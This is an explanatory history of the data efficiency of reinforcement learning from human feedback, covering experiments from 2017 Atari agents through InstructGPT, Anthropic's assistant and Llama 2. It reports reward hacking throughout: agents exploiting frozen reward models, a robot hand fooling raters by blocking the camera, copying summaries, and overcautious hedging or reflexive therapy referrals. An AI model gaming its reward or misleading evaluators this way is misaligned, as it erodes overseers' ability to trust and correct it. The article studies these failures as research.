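The agent and the reward model both started from random parameters, so pretraining played no part, though it is often the first explanation people give for why RLHF needs so few labels. On Atari, the reward model had to learn to interpret 84-by-84-pixel images from 5,500 comparisons, and it trained on only the latest 3,000 of them at any time.

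A network with many parameters can learn a simple rule from little data, especially when its training discourages complicated rules. LeCun's way of counting bits makes the results here look impossible or close to it. Judging from the layer sizes, the reward model for the backflipping robot had around 5,000 parameters, and the Atari one had somewhere between 65,000 and 215,000. The 900 yes-or-no answers about the backflip supply less than a fifth of a bit per parameter. But the rules to be learned were simple. In the robotics tasks, the network received positions and speeds directly, and the true rewards were at most quadratic functions of such quantities. The researchers' hand-written backflip reward is six lines of code, around 200 characters. The 900 answers contain at most 113 bytes, which is small but not absurdly small for a goal of that size.

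The 2017 experiments answered the objection about cost better than the one about complicated values. They showed that a few hours of labelling can direct a thousand hours of practice when the goal is easy to recognize, but left open how many labels a network with no prior knowledge would need to learn a goal like "safe driving" or "a helpful answer".

The two laboratories drew different conclusions about whether the method needed fewer labels. One version of the paper argued that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, because the labels for an Atari run already cost about as much as the computing. But DeepMind's announcement said that the number of comparisons would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. Both could be right, because a physical robot, unlike a simulated agent, can't practise for 70 hours during one hour of labelling.

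### Removing parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues also tested their design by taking out one component at a time, using synthetic labels.

Choosing questions by disagreement did not reliably improve results, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The team had called the rule a crude approximation to choosing questions by the expected value of each answer. A plausible reason for the failures is that the three small networks' predictions differed most on odd moments that hardly mattered for the task. A follow-up on Atari a year later also found no gain from the rule and went back to random pairs. Choosing more informative questions remained a problem for later work.

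Clips worked much better than single frames, though the team compared the two only on the robots. A single frame conveys less and saves raters little time, because people need a while to understand what they are looking at. For clips longer than a second or two, rating time grows with length. The team chose the shortest clips in that range.

Comparisons also worked better than numerical scores on the robotics tasks, where rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

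The most important test was of offline collection, in which all the labels came from the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Early in training, an agent loses points constantly and seldom wins one, so clips from that period probably teach the reward model little except that missing the ball is bad. An agent that maximizes this partial reward gains nothing by ending the rally. With online collection, people would see clips of the endless rallies and could prefer clips in which the agent scored.

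### Agents that exploited a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested the reward models more severely. They trained agents on nine games, with up to 6,800 labels each. Then they froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage, since its reward model was fully trained from the first step.

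The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in three: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. Researchers later studied the same effect in language models and called it overoptimization.

The original agents used the same kind of reward model but mostly avoided exploiting its errors. When an agent began to exploit one, people were soon shown clips of the behaviour to compare, and their new labels corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the feedback had stopped.

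A few thousand comparisons were therefore enough to guide one agent through the situations it happened to reach, with corrections along the way, but not always enough to guide a different agent that might reach other situations. Christiano had complained before 2017 that labels on a system's own behaviour are hard to reuse, and a learned reward model only partly solved this problem.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, reproduced the problem with synthetic labels on a simulated running robot. When they trained the first agent for longer between rounds of questions, it ran better, but a new agent trained on the finished reward model did worse. They hypothesize that a skilled first agent supplies almost only clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the stages between bad running and good, which a new agent has to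 pass through. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in a small two-room test world, but McKinney and colleagues caution that this may not work on larger problems.

### Demonstrations and biased raters

Ibarz and colleagues had set out to fix another weakness, which is that a rater can only choose between things the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, an untrained agent almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so nearly every pair shows two equally useless clips. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress there or in Private Eye at any number of labels the team tried.

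To address this, Ibarz and colleagues first had the agent imitate a few games played by an expert, between three and nine depending on the game. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance, and often a single recorded game was enough for a clear improvement. They reason that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, while a demonstration shows the agent directly where to go. In Enduro, however, the expert played worse than the trained agents, and imitation held them back.

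The team estimated that the contractors made mistakes on 5% to 10% of the pairs. When it added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, the agents performed almost as well in most games, with Montezuma's Revenge the main exception.

Consistent bias did more harm. In Pong and Breakout, raters favored hitting the ball over scoring points, presumably to encourage a useful habit. The agent learned that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Rewarding progress had worked for Enduro in the 2017 experiments, but here a similar instinct taught the agent the wrong goal, and more labels from the same raters would only have reinforced it.

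Sometimes the raters couldn't see what the robot was doing. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. It looked as if it was grasping the object, so people approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth visible.

### Whether enough feedback would be affordable

By late 2018 the method worked on games and simulated robots, and DeepMind's researchers were considering what would stop it from working on harder tasks. Leike and colleagues list the amount of feedback as the first challenge. With unlimited data, they write, a reward model could simply be a table of every situation and its value. Whether it can become accurate enough with the labels a realistic budget will buy depends on how well it generalizes from the situations people have judged to those they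 haven't.

They then suggest that the problem might become easier as agents become more capable. An agent that works well on a broad range of real-world tasks may have had to learn concepts such as fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking. Explaining what a user wants in terms of those concepts could take much less effort than teaching them from scratch. This is one answer to the objection that values are too complex to learn from examples.

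Leike and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. Image classifiers make confident mistakes on images altered too slightly for a person to notice, which suggests that networks can do a task well without using the same concepts as people. An agent built on such a network could fit all its labels and still generalize in a way nobody intended. In that case, more labels might not be enough, and the network would need built-in tendencies closer to human ones.

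They had little evidence either way. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention learning from the huge existing stock of human video and prose as a way to reduce the feedback needed, but they report no experiment on it. The nearest thing to a test was in an appendix by Ibarz and colleagues, who built the Atari reward model on layers from a network already trained to classify small photographs. This saved a few labels on a few games. But the photographs showed things like frogs and trucks, which have little to do with Montezuma's Revenge and nothing to do with fairness, so the result was barely relevant to the conjecture.

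## 2019 and 2020: the first language models tuned on preferences

By the end of 2018, there was almost no evidence for the conjecture that a system with human concepts would need fewer labels. Language models were the natural place to test it, since they learn from text that people wrote. But many language researchers weren't sure that reinforcement learning did anything useful to text.

### Doubts from machine translation

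Translation researchers had been trying reinforcement learning since about 2015, with a program scoring each translation. The usual score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) reported that this method helped them set a record for Chinese-to-English translation, but they called the training unstable and especially hard in large real-world systems. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes isolated gains that were difficult to repeat on stronger systems. In one case, the gain in BLEU disappeared when people judged the translations.

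*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason to expect such results. A translation model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 30,000, and reinforcement learning can only reward tokens the model produces. Suppose the model gives one acceptable word a probability of 60%, another 30%, and the best word 1%. In a handful of tries, it will probably produce only the acceptable words, and if they earn some reward, they become even more likely.

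The team simulated this with probabilities from a real translation model, giving the best token a reward of 2, the other leading candidates 1 and everything else 0. Within 100,000 training steps, the best token became the model's first choice only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved in a million steps. In the real translation system, the correct token was fourth or lower in about half the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the model was already "nearly" correct.

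In their other, more damaging experiment, training with BLEU-based rewards raised the system's score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72. They suspected that the training had mostly made the model's most probable words even more probable, which can raise BLEU without any information from the reward. If that were generally true, replacing BLEU with human judgments would waste money, because the gains wouldn't depend on those judgments either.

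This part of the criticism turned out not to be generally true. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) found similarly small gains, at most about half a BLEU point, when they rewarded a model on the same kind of text it had already trained on. But when they rewarded a model trained on general text for translating TED talks well, the best method raised BLEU by 6.7 points, while a constant reward added at most 0.1. The earlier experiment had rewarded the model on text it had little left to learn from. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed with the other half of the criticism. They wrote that all these methods would fail on a model with no prior training, because it would never produce a translation worth rewarding.

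That reply could not have encouraged anyone in 2019, because it came two years later. The doubts are better documented than the earlier ones about cost, since Choshen and colleagues published theirs two months before the first results on tuning GPT-2 with human preferences.

### Translation models trained on human ratings

Two projects in 2018 replaced BLEU with human feedback, and their results suggest that the number of labels is a poor measure of their usefulness. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of product titles. The ratings were close to useless for training. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings had no correlation with the users' averages. For one packet of bean seeds, the users gave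 the translated title 1 star and the annotators gave it 4.66. The users may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole transaction instead of the translation. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so product titles may just be hard to rate.

Users' searches and clicks were more informative than their ratings. The team took searches in which a user had clicked on a translated title and rewarded the translation model for using the user's search terms. This did improve the translations.

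The other project had ratings for only 800 translations. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students who knew both German and English to rate translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. They corrected for some students rating more generously than others, averaged the ratings for each sentence and trained a reward model on the averages. Reinforcement learning against that model raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1. With error-free ratings, computed from reference translations of the same 800 sentences, the result was 28.2, so the noise in the students' ratings made almost no difference. Using the students' ratings directly, without a reward model, raised BLEU only to 27.5.

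Several students rated each of the 800 translations, so there were many more judgments than translations. The reward model also trained on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which kept it from memorizing the small human set. The gain was modest compared with the 7 or so points that training on reference translations of TED talks could have added. The students' five-point ratings worked better than pairwise comparisons, which reached 27.8. OpenAI's researchers found the opposite in their own work. Pairwise comparisons may have done worse here because the 800 translations made only 400 pairs.

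### A prototype that went nowhere

OpenAI had meanwhile tried the method on language models and put it aside. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls building a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2. It used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read. The transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, wasn't yet available to them. Christiano writes that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

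Christiano gives no task, label count or result, so the failure could equally have come from a weak language model, a bug or too little tuning. He doesn't say that the model was too weak or that the same number of labels would have worked on a better one.

The essay explains the delay. Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, an estimate he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was more convinced that language was the right domain, built up a larger team in 2018. Much of the team's work was on software for training large models, while other people at OpenAI were making GPT-2.

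### Teaching GPT-2 a style

Ziegler and colleagues published their results in September 2019. They took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it further on a collection of books, so that its text would read like a novel. Then they gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write the next 24 tokens or so. Workers hired through the data company Scale AI chose among four continuations, picking the most "positive and happy" one for one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one for the other.

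In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as an offer of help. In continuations from the model tuned for happiness, the constable smiled, was obviously pleased to see them, or waved them in with twinkling eyes.

The team trained on up to 20,000 labels and then had new excerpts judged by a majority of three workers.

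| Model trained on 5,000 labels, compared with | Happy | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | preferred 88% of the time | preferred 86% |
| A model trained on 20,000 labels | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 labels collected online | 50% | 48% |
| A model rewarded by an automatic sentiment classifier | 77% | not tested |

Using four times as many labels made almost no difference, and even 2,500 were enough for a good result on happiness. A model trained on 2,500 labels for descriptiveness did badly, but the team attributed this to chance in the reinforcement learning. They ran too few repeats to measure how much results varied by chance, so small differences in the table could also be due to chance.

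The 5,000 choices contain at most 10,000 bits, or one bit for every 77,000 parameters in the model. The real total is probably much lower. On the happiness task, two workers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random clicking. If each worker finds the best continuation with some fixed probability and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, 38% agreement means that workers were right about 56% of the time. One choice then carries about 0.3 bit instead of 2, and all 5,000 carry roughly 200 bytes, about two lines of text. This calculation wrongly treats every question as equally hard, but the order of magnitude is probably not far off.

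As in the Atari experiments, the reward model's scores far outnumbered the human judgments, here by 400 to 1. But GPT-2 and its reward model both started from a network that had already learned a lot about language. The paper cites earlier evidence that such networks can learn to recognize sentiment from very few labelled examples. Choshen and colleagues' condition was also easy to meet here. A translation usually has few good choices for the next word, but a scene in a novel can turn cheerful in many ways, and an untuned GPT-2 will sometimes write one of them.

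Offline collection worked as well as online collection, although it had failed badly in Pong. The KL penalty may be part of the reason, because it kept the tuned model's sentences similar to the ones people had judged. The Pong agent had no similar constraint to keep it close to its early behaviour.

The sentiment classifier had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, so a model could query it without limit and needed no new human labels. People still preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained with the classifier in 77% of contexts. The likely explanation is that praise for a product isn't the same thing as a happy turn in a story, so the classifier rewarded the wrong qualities however often the model queried it.

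The team also used the classifier in place of a human and counted how many of its choices a smaller model needed. The model needed 20,000 to 60,000 to score nearly as high as it did with direct access to the classifier. This is several times the 5,000 that were enough to satisfy people, but matching a particular function closely takes more information than writing something that most readers will find happier than before.

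The figure of 5,000 leaves out some of the human work. Scale AI also gave its workers test questions with known answers and threw out the labels of those who did badly. According to Ziegler and colleagues, these extra labels can easily outnumber the ones used in a short training run, though the work of finding reliable workers can be spread over several tasks.

A programming mistake showed how precisely the small reward signal could steer the model. The mistake flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English. Workers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and with the reward reversed, the model learned overnight to write only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent.

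### Summaries that copied the text

The same paper's second pair of tasks went much worse, with twelve times as many labels. The model had to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose authors often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Workers chose the best of four summaries, and this time the team collected labels online, up to 60,000 for each task. Judged by the workers' preferences, the models were superb, with one exception:

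| Model trained on 60,000 labels, compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | preferred 96% of the time | preferred 91% |
| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Workers liked the first three sentences of a text better than the model's summary and far better than the human-written one. The model had learned to do much the same thing, copying whole sentences 71% of the time in the Reddit task and 98% of the time in the news task. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with something like "hi" or "hello".

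Copying had one advantage, since copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each task and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate human summaries. That model swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together when it paraphrased. The instructions had told workers to penalize false statements but hadn't mentioned copying, so copying was a reasonable response to what the training rewarded.

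But that doesn't explain why workers rejected the human summaries so consistently. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers had found a shortcut, which was to check whether a summary's sentences appeared in the article. This takes much less time than deciding whether a paraphrase is faithful. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reported that the models matched the labelers' preferences, but that those preferences did not always match the researchers' own.

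The agreement figures fit this account. The workers were supposed to supply the researchers' judgment, but on Reddit summaries a worker chose the same option as another worker 46% of the time and the same option as a researcher only 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time. On the happiness task, by contrast, workers agreed with researchers slightly more often (44%) than with each other (38%).

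More labels did not reliably help. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases but lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60%. On news, the 60,000-label model was roughly level with the 15,000-label model. Some of this is noise from single runs. But even a reward model that predicted the workers' choices perfectly would have rewarded copying, so no number of labels from the same people would have fixed the problem.

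The researchers blamed mostly data quality, which they thought had suffered partly because labels were collected while the model was training. Training couldn't wait long for labels, so by the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. A fault in any part of the system also stopped the whole system. They planned to collect future labels in batches and inspect each batch before using it.

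They also suggested asking people what is wrong with a summary instead of which summary is best. People who weigh faults differently may choose different summaries but still agree that a particular fault is there. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) later tested a similar idea. After a model was trained on summaries revised using just 100 pieces of written feedback, people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points.

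### Labelling done by hand

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, returned to summarising Reddit posts. They kept the basic algorithm but overhauled the labelling process. They also used better models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and a design like GPT-3's, and fine-tuned them on human-written summaries before collecting any comparisons. Because they changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the labels alone.

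The researchers first made many comparisons themselves and argued about the disagreements. They then hired people through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and gave them paid training that showed which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, so they had less reason to rush. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, because a vague summary is easy to excuse once the reader knows the story. They then read the post and compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers kept in touch with labelers through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed those who performed worst.

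On the set of comparisons that the team checked most closely, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in agreement between labelers and researchers seen in 2019 had closed. The percentages can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones, because these were choices between two options, where chance alone gives 50%. Across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

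A majority vote of three labelers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team mostly chose to label three times as many pairs once each. It also tried leaving out labels marked as uncertain and labels from less reliable labelers. Neither helped, so noisy labels were worth keeping as long as the labelers were trying to answer the right question.

The comparisons arrived in stages. The first reward model learned from about 11,000, the second from 42,000, the third from 47,000 and the last from 64,832. Later batches included summaries by newly trained policies, so people kept judging the kind of text that the current models wrote. The paper calls this offline collection, but it lies between the two extremes, since the labels didn't all come from the starting model. (The public training set is larger than the paper's total. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues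 (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, counted 92,858 comparisons in it. It isn't clear why.)

Each comparison also took much longer. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for a pair of Atari clips. The training set had about 12 times as many labels as an Atari run and took at least 400 times as many hours.

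### What 65,000 careful comparisons bought

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate those users, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better still, and labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top score, 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the Reddit users' summaries.

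The tuned models won partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, but the larger model still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model also favored longer summaries more than people did. When labelers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

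The models had learned more than the writing habits of Reddit users. Without any training on news, they summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Given a summary and a version that reversed who did what to whom, the reward model scored the correct one higher 97% of the time.

To separate the effects of data and model size, the team trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, or three doublings, therefore added a little over 3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest, or more than six doublings, added about 11. A developer with 8,000 comparisons could have gained as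 much accuracy by using a model four times larger as by collecting eight times as many labels. The largest of the main reward models was already approaching the accuracy of a single human labeler, so more labels had less room to improve it.

These figures measure how well the reward model predicts people's choices, and predicting them well doesn't always lead to good summaries. In a separate experiment, the team used the reward model trained on about 47,000 comparisons and steadily weakened the KL penalty. The summaries improved at first. Then people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted that they were getting better, until its scores were inversely related to human preference. The 47,000 comparisons were enough for light training but not for heavy training.

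The comparison with supervised models also didn't test whether it would have worked as well to have the labelers spend their thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues considered that test too expensive. Their supervised models had learned from well over 100,000 summaries, but those were whatever Reddit users had happened to write. The results therefore show that good comparisons worked better than a larger number of mediocre demonstrations, but not whether an hour of a labeler's time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

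Huang and colleagues have since rebuilt the whole process on open models, repeating each training run with four random seeds. Larger models again did better, and GPT-3.5, used in place of human judges, rated the best model's summaries above the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the runs with their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimized badly. They produced strings of words with no spaces, which the reward model scored highly and GPT-3.5 rejected more than 80% of the time.

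Christiano recalls that the team refined the method in the 2020 paper until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

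## 2021 to 2023: assistants and the labels behind them

OpenAI's customers wanted a model that would follow whatever instructions they typed, not just summarize. In early 2021 the company gave them a trial version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. The prompts they sent it became most of the material for the version trained on comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022.

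### What the InstructGPT labelers did

| Stage | Prompts | From labelers | From customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The middle row counts 33,000 prompts, though people often describe them as comparisons. Each prompt had four to nine ranked answers, or 6 to 36 pairs, so the rankings yield between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. Ouyang and colleagues say there were an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. A ranking of five answers has ten pairs, so typical rankings were probably closer to four answers than to nine.

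The number of rankings also understates the labelers' work. Before ranking the answers, a labeler graded each one from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

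With only 40 labelers, the reward model could have learned their individual habits. To test this, the team divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. New labelers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. This suggests that the labels mostly captured tastes the labelers shared, though the new labelers came from the same hiring companies and can't be taken to represent users in general.

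### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers began GPT-3's prompt with carefully chosen examples to help the model follow instructions.

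This training took far less compute than pretraining. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640, about 60 times as much. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, more work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model.

Every policy, including the one with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from scores given by a reward model with 6 billion. Early runs of the last stage made the models worse at reading comprehension and translation, so the team mixed in eight pretraining examples for every episode, which reversed most of the decline.

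Training on far more data of a less suitable kind produced worse models. The team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn academic language tasks into instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the one trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

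### Following instructions in French

An automatic classifier labelled 96% of the InstructGPT data as English, and the team thought the true share might be 99% or more. Yet the largest model could often follow instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code, which was also rare in the training data.

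This evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the effect and didn't count successes. They also noticed that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. But the examples suggest why a small number of labels could cover so many requests. GPT-3 had already learned French from its pretraining text and could do such tasks with careful prompting. The labels seem to have taught it to treat requests as instructions to follow, and this carried over to languages that most labelers couldn't read.

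Unwanted lessons can carry over in the same way. When researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected they had caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

### Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons

A month later, researchers at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, described their own assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). People chatted with a model of 52 billion parameters. At each turn, they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model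 and chose the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could see how badly it might behave.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

The total is about 162,000. Anthropic used no stage of human-written demonstrations. It trained the base model to behave as if a set of example conversations always preceded the user's message, and went straight from there to reinforcement learning. (The reward model had also practised on ready-made comparisons from websites such as Reddit before it saw any of these labels.)

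The labelling was looser than in OpenAI's projects. Bai and colleagues let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and picked workers by how well they wrote rather than how well they judged. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If both groups erred independently and equally often, each was right about 75% of the time. Each label would then have carried about 0.2 bits of information, and all 162,000 labels together about 4 kilobytes.

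Such noisy labels were still useful. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained only on the workers' choices. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually hard. The model probably did better than the workers because careless choices follow no pattern, so a network fitted to thousands of choices learns mainly what the workers had in common.

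### Fresh labels each week

Roughly every week for about five weeks, the team gave the workers its best models, added their new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch.

To test whether this helped, they compared two models trained on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the starting model's replies, while the other drew a third of its comparisons from each row of the table. Workers clearly preferred the second model, so including newer labels improved the result even though the total number of labels was the same. The workers may also have become better at the job over the weeks, which would have made the later labels more accurate.

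Online collection had made no difference when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write in a particular style. Anthropic's models probably moved much further from their starting point, because their KL penalty was so weak that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. A policy that moves that far soon writes replies unlike any that people have judged. The team found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of excellent replies in the data.

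Workers' choices also become harder to predict as the replies improve, because people then choose between them on finer points. The final reward model predicted the choice correctly 74% of the time for replies from the starting model, 70% for replies selected as the best of several, and 67% for replies from RLHF models.

### More labels or a larger model

Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula to the accuracy of reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons:

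$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model about half a point. In any base, a doubling of the data is worth about twice as much as a doubling of the model, so a developer who wanted to avoid doubling the labels would need a reward model more than four times as large.

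For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues had found the reverse. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. Extra labels may have helped more with conversation because it covers far more kinds of request than summarizing does. Neither formula is a general law, since accuracy didn't follow a simple trend when Bai and colleagues trained on the same summary comparisons.

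The effect of RLHF also depended on the size of the policy. Anthropic trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and tested them on standard questions about general knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before with examples.

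In programming too, RLHF improved the largest code models and harmed the small ones, even though the labels contained hardly any code. But putting a few examples in the untuned code model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, so the labels had probably made existing skill easier to use without adding any. The small models were also at a disadvantage because nearly all the labels were for replies written by the 52-billion-parameter model.

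Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which fits this reading. If a policy changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, its KL divergence grows like $\epsilon^2$, while its reward usually grows like $\epsilon$, which gives this relation. The relation should break down once the changes are large, so its holding for so long suggests that most of the training made fairly small adjustments to what the model already did, though Bai and colleagues offered this as a conjecture.

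The harmlessness data was large, at 44,000 comparisons, but it contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to be harmless, and the workers had always continued the conversation with the worse reply. As a result, the model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. An early version of the assistant told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure.

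### "Remarkably little data"

In March 2023, a year after the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that RLHF works remarkably well with what he considered "remarkably little data". He gave no figure and didn't say whether he meant labels, prompts or something else. He was describing how a model becomes more useful. When Fridman wondered why a little human guidance made such a difference, Altman suggested that the model was just much easier to use.

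The InstructGPT labels support Altman's remark when compared with the amount of pretraining text. But he was speaking about his own company's products, and he did not say how much data OpenAI was using by then.

Four months later, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language models, reported a far larger number of human comparisons: 1,418,091. If each took two minutes, the least time a summary comparison took, the labelling took about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. Even so, the choices contain at most 177 kilobytes of information. That is only two to nine times the maximum for InstructGPT's rankings, because a ranking of several answers carries more information than a choice between two.

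Some of the difference arises because Meta's total covers two goals, helpfulness and safety, with a separate reward model for each, and five successive versions of the chatbot. Meta collected labels in weekly batches on the latest models' answers, for the same reason as Anthropic.

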